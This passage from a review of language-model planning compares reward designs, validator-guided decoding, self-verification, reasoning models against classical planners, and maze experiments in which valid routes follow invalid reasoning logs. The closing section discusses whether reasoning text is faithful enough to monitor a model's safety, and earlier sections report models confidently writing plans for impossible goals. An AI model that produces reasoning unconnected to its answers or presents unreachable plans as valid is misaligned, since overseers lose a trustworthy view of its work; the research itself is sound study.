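### Why one reward transferred and another did not

Huang and colleagues also used reinforcement learning, but their reward keeps part of the old proxy. A valid plan scores 1. A failed plan scores the length of the longest unbroken run of actions it shares with the reference plan, divided by the length of the reference plan. They chose this reward to give the model some feedback even when none of its plans worked.

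The two rewards can rank the same failures in opposite orders. The table scores two failed plans for the three-block problem.

| Failed plan | Validator reward | Overlap reward |
|---|---|---|
| C never put down | −0.1 | 4/6 = 0.67 |
| B left on the table | 0.1 | 2/6 = 0.33 |

The plan that never puts C down shares its last four actions with the reference, so it scores well on overlap even though it fails at its second action. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that relying on a single reference biases the reward against other solutions. Some rewards do not check validity at all. *Reinforced Embodied Planning with Verifiable Reward for Real-World Robotic Manipulation* (2025) calls its reward "verifiable", but the program scores a plan's format and its similarity to a reference plan.

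*SLoSa* gives partial credit without comparing wording. For a failed plan, a classical planner finds the shortest way to the goal from a state the plan reached, and compares its length with that of the shortest plan from the start. By this measure, the plan that leaves B on the table has made no progress, because the goal is still six actions away. The drawback is that training again depends on a classical planner, which has to solve a new problem for each failed plan.

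Despite its flaws, the overlap reward produced some transfer. Huang and colleagues trained on a tenth of their long problems and tested on the rest and on the two new domains.

| Test problems | Valid before | Valid after | Executable before | Executable after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer plans | 34.8% | 41.5% | 42.3% | 51.3% |
| New domains | 0% | 12.5% | 20.1% | 23.0% |
| Obfuscated domains | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

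Part of the gain on longer plans could come from training on some long problems. Supervised training on the same problems helped less, so the reward probably contributed too. In the new domains, the share of executable plans hardly changed, but more than half of them now reached the goal.

The overlap reward alone is not enough to produce this result, because it gave 0% in the new domains when Huang and colleagues started from the model they had trained to mark its own mistakes. It may still have helped, since it favours actions that occur in a successful plan, while the validator reward gives some credit to a legal but pointless plan.

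Other differences between the two experiments could explain the result. Huang and colleagues' model was much larger, at 7 billion parameters against 1.7 billion, and its input was in English instead of PDDL. Its reinforcement learning used longer problems than its supervised training, which may have made it less likely to repeat familiar plans. The two experiments also used different new domains. Training the same model once with each reward and testing both versions on the same new domains would isolate the effect of the reward, but neither group did this.

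### Writing out and checking each state

A reward for the whole plan doesn't identify which action was wrong. *Teaching LLMs to Plan*, by Verma, La and colleagues, presents PDDL-Instruct, a two-phase training method that makes the model write the state after every action so that VAL can check each step.

In the first phase, the model learns from correct and deliberately incorrect plans, each with an explanation. For each action, the explanation lists the preconditions, whether they hold, and the resulting state. Training still uses next-token loss, now on the explanation as well as the plan.

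In the second phase, the model solves problems itself, writing each state, action and next state. VAL checks the steps and returns either a verdict on each action (binary feedback) or a verdict plus an explanation of the error (detailed feedback). The cycle of writing, feedback and further training repeats up to 10 or 15 times.

Each round has two training stages. One aims to improve the reasoning. Its loss counts the facts that differ between the model's next state and the correct one, then adds a small penalty for errors that VAL found. If the model unstacks C from A but leaves out "A clear" and keeps "hand empty", the count is 2. The other stage aims to improve the finished plan. Its loss is a fixed penalty for an invalid plan plus a term for how well the model predicted VAL's verdict.

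These losses measure logical coherence directly, but their formulas don't show how the model learns from them. Gradient descent needs a loss that changes smoothly with the model's parameters. A count of wrong facts and a fixed penalty don't change smoothly, so some further step must turn them into a training signal, as GRPO does with its rewards.

Verma and colleagues tested the method on 100 problems from each of three domains. The table shows the share of valid plans from the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 with up to 15 rounds of feedback.

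| Training | Blocksworld | Obfuscated Blocksworld | Logistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 1% | 11% |
| First phase only | 78% | 32% | 23% |
| Second phase only, detailed feedback | 72% | 17% | 45% |
| Both phases, binary feedback | 89% | 49% | 72% |
| Both phases, detailed feedback | 94% | 64% | 79% |

Both phases contributed, and detailed feedback beat binary feedback in every comparison. The advantage was largest in the obfuscated domain, where wrongly applied effects were the most common cause of the remaining failures. The model seems to have had more trouble working out what an action changes when the names were meaningless. GPT-4 ended with similar scores of 91%, 59% and 78%. The Llama-3 results are easier to interpret, because GPT-4's weights are not public and it is unclear how Verma and colleagues could have applied their own losses to it.

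They conclude that the method improves planning "in a domain-general manner". They show that it works in three domains, but don't identify any of these as absent from training. They also don't report separate results for plans longer than those in training, where Huang and colleagues found that writing out state changes didn't help. The method excludes conditional effects, so it could not handle the jointed object that Teriyaki's plans manipulate. Every version that wrote out its states in the second phase also received feedback from VAL, so the results don't show how much each contributed to the gain.

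Emami and colleagues' results are a reason not to credit writing out states alone. Among the planners they trained to do this without feedback from a validator, those that learned from random walks did worse than those that learned from a classical planner's plans, even on problems of a size used in training.

One of PDDL-Instruct's own training examples presents an invalid plan as correct. The example correctly rejects a plan that stacks A on B without picking A up, then gives this "correct sequence": pick up A, stack A on B, pick up B, stack B on C. But the hand can't pick up B with A on top of it. The explanation reads well and uses the right terms, but a single run of VAL would have exposed the mistake.

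### Pruning illegal actions during generation

A validator can also help a model after training. *Enhancing GPT-based Planning Policies by Model-based Plan Validation*, by Rossetti, Tummolo and colleagues, adds a validator to PlanGPT, which had been trained on 70,000 planning problems per domain.

They built the validator into beam search, an alternative to greedy decoding that keeps several partial plans at once, in this case ten. At each step, beam search extends all ten, ranks the results by the probability of the whole text so far, and keeps the best ten. In the new version, whenever the latest tokens complete an action, the validator checks its preconditions. If one doesn't hold, the program sets the partial plan's probability to zero and another plan takes its place.

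Suppose a model has written "unstack c a" and gives "pick-up b" a probability of 0.6 and "put-down c" a probability of 0.4 as the next action. Greedy decoding chooses "pick-up b" and the plan fails. A decoder that keeps both partial plans can use the validator to reject the one with "pick-up b" and continue with "put-down c". Greedy decoding cannot use the validator this way because it keeps only one partial plan.

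The table gives the share of problems solved, from more than 6,000 per domain.

| Domain | Greedy decoding | Beam search | Beam search with validator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 99.5% | 99.6% | 99.9% |
| Depots | 79.7% | 91.0% | 97.3% |
| Driverlog | 71.3% | 80.4% | 87.8% |
| Floor-tile | 94.4% | 96.6% | 100% |
| Logistics | 66.6% | 63.7% | 79.5% |
| Satellite | 85.1% | 95.0% | 97.0% |
| VisitAll | 94.0% | 97.8% | 99.0% |
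| Zenotravel | 90.2% | 98.4% | 99.9% |

Ordinary beam search looks for a plan with a higher overall probability than greedy decoding would find. It raised validity in seven domains but lowered it in Logistics, so the more probable text was not always the better plan. The validator raised validity in all eight domains and added 4 to 5 seconds to the usual 10 or so per plan.

The validator removed every broken precondition but did not ensure that plans reached the goal. In Depots, ordinary beam search produced about 560 plans with a broken precondition. Adding the validator produced 446 more valid plans, but it also raised the number of legal plans that missed the goal from 75 to 189. That number rose from 1,126 to 1,360 in Logistics, while in Driverlog the share of such plans fell from 15% to 12%.

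Many of these plans were presumably making no progress toward the goal before they broke a rule. Pruning the illegal action lets the model continue, but the same model still chooses the next action. The validator can confirm that a finished plan reaches the goal, but it accepts any partial plan whose actions are all legal. To reject one that can no longer reach the goal, it would have to establish that no continuation works, which is itself a planning problem. Even that check would not help in Blocksworld, where the goal stays reachable from every legal state and a model can move blocks around indefinitely without making an unrecoverable mistake.

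In *Integrating Classical Planners with GPT-based Planning Policies*, Tummolo, Rossetti and colleagues used a classical planner, LPG, to repair invalid plans from PlanGPT. PlanGPT writes a complete plan and a validator checks it. If the plan fails, LPG repairs it, starting either from the whole plan or from the part before the first illegal action. This can fix plans that miss the goal, but LPG seldom needed a starting plan. Without one, it solved at least 99.9% of the test problems in seven of the eight domains within five minutes. In the eighth, Floor-tile, PlanGPT alone solved 99.6% and LPG alone solved 93.5%, although PlanGPT had learned from LPG's plans.

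### Can a model judge its own plans?

A validator needs a formal domain file, which many everyday tasks lack. A language model could replace the validator if it could recognise valid plans. This seems plausible because checking a plan is computationally easier than finding one, but Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) argue in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* that this difference is irrelevant if a model mostly retrieves familiar patterns instead of computing an answer.

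Stechly and colleagues asked GPT-4 to judge 500 Blocksworld plans and 500 plans for the obfuscated version. In Blocksworld, it accepted 64 of the 345 invalid plans and rejected 24 of the 155 valid ones, so about a third of the plans it accepted were invalid. They reported an accuracy of 71.8%, although these error counts imply 82%. In the obfuscated version, it rejected 100 of the 103 valid plans. Its accuracy there was 79.6%, only slightly above the 79.4% it would have scored by rejecting every plan.

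They then let GPT-4 write plans and revise them for up to 15 rounds, with feedback either from GPT-4 itself or from VAL. In another test, GPT-4 received no feedback and tried again until VAL accepted a plan.

| Method | Blocksworld | Obfuscated Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 40% | 4% |
| GPT-4 judges its own plans | 55% | 0% |
| VAL reports only that the plan is wrong | 60% | 10% |
| VAL reports the first error | 87% | 8% |
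| VAL reports every error | 83% | 6% |
| Up to 15 fresh attempts, checked by VAL | 68% | 9% |
| Up to 25 fresh attempts, checked by VAL | 72% | 14% |

Stechly and colleagues conclude that the content of the feedback matters little and that most of the benefit comes from many guesses and a reliable check. The results on the obfuscated problems fit that conclusion. In Blocksworld, however, feedback that named the first error raised the success rate from 60% to 87%, well above the rate for fresh attempts.

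Self-judgment did better in a later test. Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, gave Gemini 1.5 Pro the domain file and told it to look up the preconditions of each action in a plan, check whether they held, and write out the resulting state. If it judged the plan wrong, it tried again, up to ten times. The table compares this with feedback from VAL.

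| Problems | One attempt | Model judges its own plans | Feedback from VAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 3–5 blocks | 49.8% | 89.3% | 91.5% |
| Blocksworld, 3–7 blocks | 57.2% | 79.5% | 92.7% |
| Obfuscated Blocksworld | 22.3% | 37.8% | 37.3% |
| Logistics | 60.7% | 93.2% | 95.0% |

For the first and third rows, the model judged each plan five times and took a majority vote. In the obfuscated domain, more than 60% of the problems remained unsolved even with feedback from VAL, so the main difficulty there was writing a valid plan rather than recognising one.

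Most of the improvement came from the instructions to the judge. On a separate set of problems with 3 to 7 blocks, the full instructions raised validity from 56% to 79.5%. When Bohnet and colleagues removed the domain file from the instructions, validity fell to 74.4%. It fell to 64.0% when they also removed the three-step procedure, and to 57.5%, almost no better than a single attempt, when they also removed the instruction to verify each action. The model judged plans well when it wrote out the checks a validator performs, but its general impression of a plan helped very little.

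Even the careful version erred mostly by accepting invalid plans. In this set-up, that is more harmful than rejecting valid ones, because a rejected plan only leads to another attempt, while an accepted plan ends the process and goes to the user.

These results come from general models that are now at least two years old, and how well the method worked depended on the model's ability. Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved from 68.0% to 89.5% on the smaller Blocksworld problems, but the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 did not improve on Blocksworld at all. Most of the fine-tuned planners that researchers have tested are even smaller, so they probably need an external validator more than large models do.

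## What reasoning models show about fluency and validity

Most fine-tuned planners are small, so their failures don't show whether language models in general can plan. Between 2022 and 2024, Subbarao Kambhampati, Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues at Arizona State University argued that language models can't plan, and instead write plans that look right without working out how each action changes the state. Reasoning models, which companies train to write long intermediate text before they answer, have since overturned the broad form of that claim.

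### The sceptical position

Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues (2022) built *PlanBench* to distinguish planning from recall, which they argued is hard to do with everyday tasks. PlanBench therefore states a domain's rules in the prompt and checks the answers with a program. Its main set has 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks. Besides writing plans, PlanBench tests seven related abilities. The table gives some results from a later version of the paper, for GPT-4 and an older OpenAI model.

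| Task | InstructGPT-3 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Write a valid plan | 7% | 34% |
| Predict the state after a series of actions | 1% | 32% |
| Judge a plan and identify any fault | 12% | 59% |
| Solve the example problem again with its goal facts reordered | 78% | 77% |

In the last task, the prompt already contains a plan that works, so the model only has to copy it. The two models did equally well there, although GPT-4 wrote five times as many valid plans of its own. GPT-4 scored 32% at predicting states, which is the most direct evidence that it did not reliably track how states change.

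PlanBench also includes obfuscated problems, which replace the usual names with misleading words or random strings. Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) reported in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* that GPT-4's share of valid Blocksworld plans fell from 34% to 4% with misleading words and 2% with random strings. Having GPT-4 write out the state before and after every action raised the score with misleading words only to 9%. Even explaining in the prompt how to translate those words back into ordinary Blocksworld terms raised it only to 10%.

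Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, concluded that the models were probably doing "approximate retrieval" of plans. They also argued that a language model can't be doing principled reasoning when it answers at once, because it takes the same time to produce each token however hard the question is. They considered the objection that a model could write out its steps first, and replied that this changes the original prompt or training. They warned that a model's plans may look reasonable to a lay reader and still fail when someone carries them out, and proposed using models to suggest plans for external programs to check.

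The evidence on fine-tuning was weaker. Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 800 Blocksworld plans, and it solved 20% of the test problems. They took this as a sign that fine-tuning had little effect, although the same model had solved only 1% without it. Capitanelli and Mastrogiovanni's model also failed on most problems after 1,000 examples but solved nearly all after 8,000. The low score may therefore be due more to the small amount of training than to the limits of fine-tuning.

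### The first reasoning models

The turning point was OpenAI's o1-preview, which the sceptics Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati tested within a week of its release in September 2024 (*LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*). It solved 97.8% of the 600 Blocksworld problems, compared with 62.6% for the best earlier model. It also solved 52.8% of the problems with misleading names and 37.3% of those with random strings as names. The researchers described this as a move from approximate retrieval to approximate reasoning.

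The improvement was limited. On 110 problems with 6 to 20 blocks, all needing at least 20 actions, o1-preview solved only 23.6%. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), a follow-up by the same group, found that the model solved 94% of Logistics problems with ordinary names and 52% of those with obfuscated names.

The model also wrote plans for impossible goals. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati made 100 Blocksworld problems unsolvable by adding an impossible fact to each goal. The model identified 27 as unsolvable and wrote complete plans for 54. When the problems used random names, it wrote plans for 79% of the unsolvable ones and called 11.5% of the solvable ones impossible. If a model writes fluent plans for both reachable and unreachable goals, a fluent plan is no evidence that its goal can be reached.

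This weakness persists in some later tests. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., 2026) tested four models on 50 tasks described in English, ten of them impossible. The models recognised the impossible tasks in under 10% of runs. The best set-up solved 78% of the solvable tasks when the model wrote a complete plan, but at most 40% when it acted step by step and an illegal action ended the run. In principle, acting step by step should be no harder, because the model could write a complete plan first and then follow it, but most models acted without checking the state. One of the four was the older Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, so these results may understate what the best current models can do.

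### Frontier models against classical planners

Corrêa and colleagues set a much harder test, first posting results in November 2025 and adding newer models in 2026. They generated 360 new tasks, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, with the same range of sizes as the competition's tasks. The largest Blocksworld task had 477 blocks. Each model received the domain and task in PDDL, two worked examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt and no tools, and VAL checked its plan.

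The researchers compared the models with three classical planners, each limited to 30 minutes and 8 gibibytes of memory per task. The strongest was Scorpion Maidu, a winner at the 2023 competition. The table gives the number of tasks solved out of 45 in each domain.

| Domain | Scorpion Maidu | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5, obfuscated | Gemini 3.1 Pro, obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 29 | 21 | 34 | 12 | 31 |
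| Child-snack | 23 | 38 | 44 | 33 | 40 |
| Floor-tile | 21 | 10 | 25 | 3 | 18 |
| Miconic (lifts) | 45 | 35 | 36 | 28 | 35 |
| Rovers | 31 | 14 | 16 | 10 | 15 |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | 22 | 15 | 15 | 7 | 14 |
| Spanner | 30 | 45 | 45 | 38 | 44 |
| Transport | 33 | 27 | 30 | 21 | 34 |
| Total of 360 | 234 | 205 | 245 | 152 | 231 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 11 more tasks than the best single planner, but with one attempt at each task, that lead is too small to establish that it is the better planner overall. The lead also depends on Child-snack and Spanner, which involve repetitive sequences of actions. In the other six domains, Scorpion Maidu solved 181 tasks and Gemini solved 156. Using the best of the three planners for each domain would have solved 253 tasks.

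The progress over earlier language models is much larger than these uncertainties. GPT-3.5 solved none of the 360 tasks, GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-5 solved 205. In the obfuscated version, GPT-4.1 solved none and GPT-5 solved 152. The claim that language models cannot plan by themselves is therefore no longer true in general.

Gemini 3.1 Pro still left 115 of the 360 tasks unsolved, about a third. Newer models may do better. Armony and colleagues found that GPT 6 Sol solved every Blocksworld and Satellite problem it received in PDDL, but they did not use these 360 tasks.

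The classical planners still need fewer computing resources. They ran on a single processor core and typically solved tasks within seconds, while DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that solved 157 tasks, needs more than 1,000 gibibytes of graphics memory. Corrêa and colleagues estimate that the language models use orders of magnitude more energy than the planners, even when they solve as many tasks.

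### How much the names still matter

Obfuscation reduces the number of valid plans less in newer models than in older ones. The table's first two rows come from PlanBench's small Blocksworld problems and the rest from the 360 competition-level tasks, all with random strings as the new names.

| Model | Valid, ordinary names | Valid, random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 34% | 2% |
| o1-preview | 98% | 37% |
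| DeepSeek-R1 | 44% | 26% |
| GPT-5 | 57% | 42% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 65% | 56% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68% | 64% |

A model could do well on obfuscated tasks by recognising a familiar domain from its structure. Corrêa and colleagues checked Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning text for signs of this. The model consistently identified Blocksworld, Floor-tile, Sokoban and Transport despite the new names, but never the other four domains.

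Obfuscation lowered the model's total by seven tasks both in the four domains it recognised (from 104 to 97) and in the others (from 141 to 134). If recognition explained its success, obfuscation should have hurt it much more in the domains it did not identify. However, Google's public interface shows only summaries of the reasoning, as Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026) note in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, so the model may have recognised a domain without the summary mentioning it.

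For weaker models, changing only the names in a problem can greatly reduce validity. When Debnath and colleagues gradually replaced the names in their Blocksworld problems, the open model Qwen 2.5-72B's validity fell from 67.5% to 62.5% with a quarter of the names replaced, 47.5% with half and 37.5% with three quarters. The model never declined to answer. It wrote more malformed and illegal actions instead, so its behaviour didn't warn users that it was failing to interpret the problem.

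### One token at a time

Reasoning models still generate their output one token at a time. DeepSeek-R1, whose design is public, is an ordinary transformer in this respect. Token-by-token generation therefore can't by itself explain why earlier models failed.

The lengths of the valid plans are also evidence against the argument that errors must accumulate. GPT-5 wrote a valid plan of 1,729 actions for a Miconic task. Teriyaki's fully trained model gets about one action in 200 wrong. At that rate, the chance of writing 1,729 actions without a mistake would be less than one in 5,000. To have an even chance, a model would need an error rate of about one in 2,500. This is the longest plan from hundreds of attempts, so it doesn't show GPT-5's usual reliability, only how low the error rate can be on a suitable task.

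The sceptics' point about constant time per token applies to a model that has to answer immediately. A reasoning model can spend more time on a harder problem by writing more tokens before it answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote substantially more reasoning text for obfuscated tasks than for ordinary ones, and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens.

Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues show more clearly how this extra text might help. They tested Gemini 3 Pro on Blocksworld problems that resemble the path-star task. The prompt lists the facts about many towers in random order. To free a block, the model must find which block is on top of it, which is on top of that one, and so on, before it can write the first "unstack". In the summaries of its reasoning, the model listed these blocks in order before turning them into actions. When it succeeded, it used about 47 reasoning tokens for each action in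 the shortest possible plan.

In the path-star experiments, models trained on routes alone had to choose the first step without writing any intermediate text, and they guessed. Writing intermediate text removes that restriction. Gemini 3 Pro could also solve a version that described the problem as a graph, with no mention of blocks or towers, although it began to fail earlier. In the set with up to 220 goal blocks, about 58% of its plans were valid and 21% were as short as possible, so Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues' description of its plans as almost perfectly optimal holds only for part of their data.

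Corrêa and colleagues think GPT-5's advantage over GPT-4.1 probably comes from its training for reasoning. Their comparison can't confirm this, because the models may also differ in size, data and other training, and OpenAI has not published these details. Training for reasoning also changes both what the training rewards and how much text the model writes before its answer. Reinforcement learning with VAL helped Belcamino and colleagues' small planner in familiar domains but left its score at zero in new ones, so rewards for valid plans are not sufficient on their own.

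### Valid plans after invalid reasoning

If intermediate text helps because it works through the problem, a valid plan should normally follow valid reasoning. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) tested this with mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. They used A*, a standard search algorithm that explores the most promising cells first, to find a route through each maze and log the cells it considered. They trained small transformers, with about 380 million parameters, to write the log followed by the route. A program checked the route and replayed the log, rejecting the log if any step was impossible, such as entering a wall.

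They trained other models on swapped logs, pairing each maze and its correct route with the log from a different maze. All of these models learned by next-token prediction, and some then had reinforcement learning to improve their routes. The table shows each model's results on new mazes of the kind it had trained on.

| Training | No loops: valid routes | No loops: valid logs among these | Loops: valid routes | Loops: valid logs among these |
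|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routes only | 10.0% | – | – | – |
| Correct logs | 79.9% | 97.7% | 56.2% | 81.1% |
| Swapped logs | 83.3% | 0% | 89.1% | 0% |
| Correct logs, then rewards | 89.6% | 98.2% | 89.1% | 43.4% |
| Swapped logs, then rewards | 99.5% | 0% | 98.5% | 0% |

In mazes without loops, correct logs raised the share of valid routes from 10% to 80%, although the training objective was still next-token prediction. Logs from the wrong maze worked at least as well, so a log does not have to describe the problem to help.

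Models trained on correct logs also wrote valid routes after invalid logs, though rarely in familiar mazes without loops. In mazes with loops, reinforcement learning made the routes much better and the logs much worse, so more than half of the valid routes followed an invalid log. Harder problems had a similar effect in a separate experiment, where a model trained on logs of 1,000 to 3,500 tokens was tested on mazes that needed logs of 4,000 to 4,500 tokens. Only 16.2% of its routes were valid, and almost half of these followed an invalid log.

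The checker also rejects a log if it leads to a different route from the one the model gives. A valid log is therefore very strong evidence of a valid route, though a route can be correct even when the checker rejects its log.

### How much the maze results prove

One impossible step among thousands of tokens makes a whole log invalid. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues chose this strict standard because they wanted to determine definitively whether a model had followed the algorithm. But a log with a single error could still have helped the model find the right route.

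The results with swapped logs show that a model can learn to do without a meaningful log, but not that a model trained on correct logs doesn't use its own. When the researchers swapped only some of the logs, the share of valid routes first fell and then recovered as the share of swapped logs approached 100%. They conclude that consistency matters more than meaning. The initial fall could also have occurred because the models were relying on their logs and some of those logs had become misleading. A more direct test would be to alter a log halfway through and see whether the route changes.

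*State over Tokens* (2025) proposes another explanation, that intermediate tokens store the state of a computation in a form that need not match their meaning in English. An "invalid" text could then still help the model reach its answer. This explanation fits the occasional errors of models trained on correct logs better than it fits the results with swapped logs. The swapped logs had no connection to the maze, so a model that imitated them faithfully would store nothing about the maze in its choice of tokens. It would have to work out the route internally while writing them.

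Researchers also disagree about whether longer reasoning reflects a harder problem. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues say it largely doesn't, because in unfamiliar mazes the length of a model's log was almost unrelated to the length of A*'s log. But in familiar mazes, the two lengths ranked the problems in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.98. Gemini 3 Pro's steady 47 tokens per action also comes from successful plans. Length may therefore track difficulty only when a model can solve the problem.

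The largest uncertainty is whether results from small maze models apply to leading reasoning models. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues got broadly similar results when they fine-tuned a Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters, though they acknowledge that not knowing its earlier training complicates the comparison. They recommend verifying a model's solutions instead of relying on its reasoning text to monitor its safety. Their results justify checking the plan but don't establish that the reasoning text of large models is uninformative. That text is long, written in ordinary language and often hidden from users, so a program can't replay it the way it can replay an A* log.
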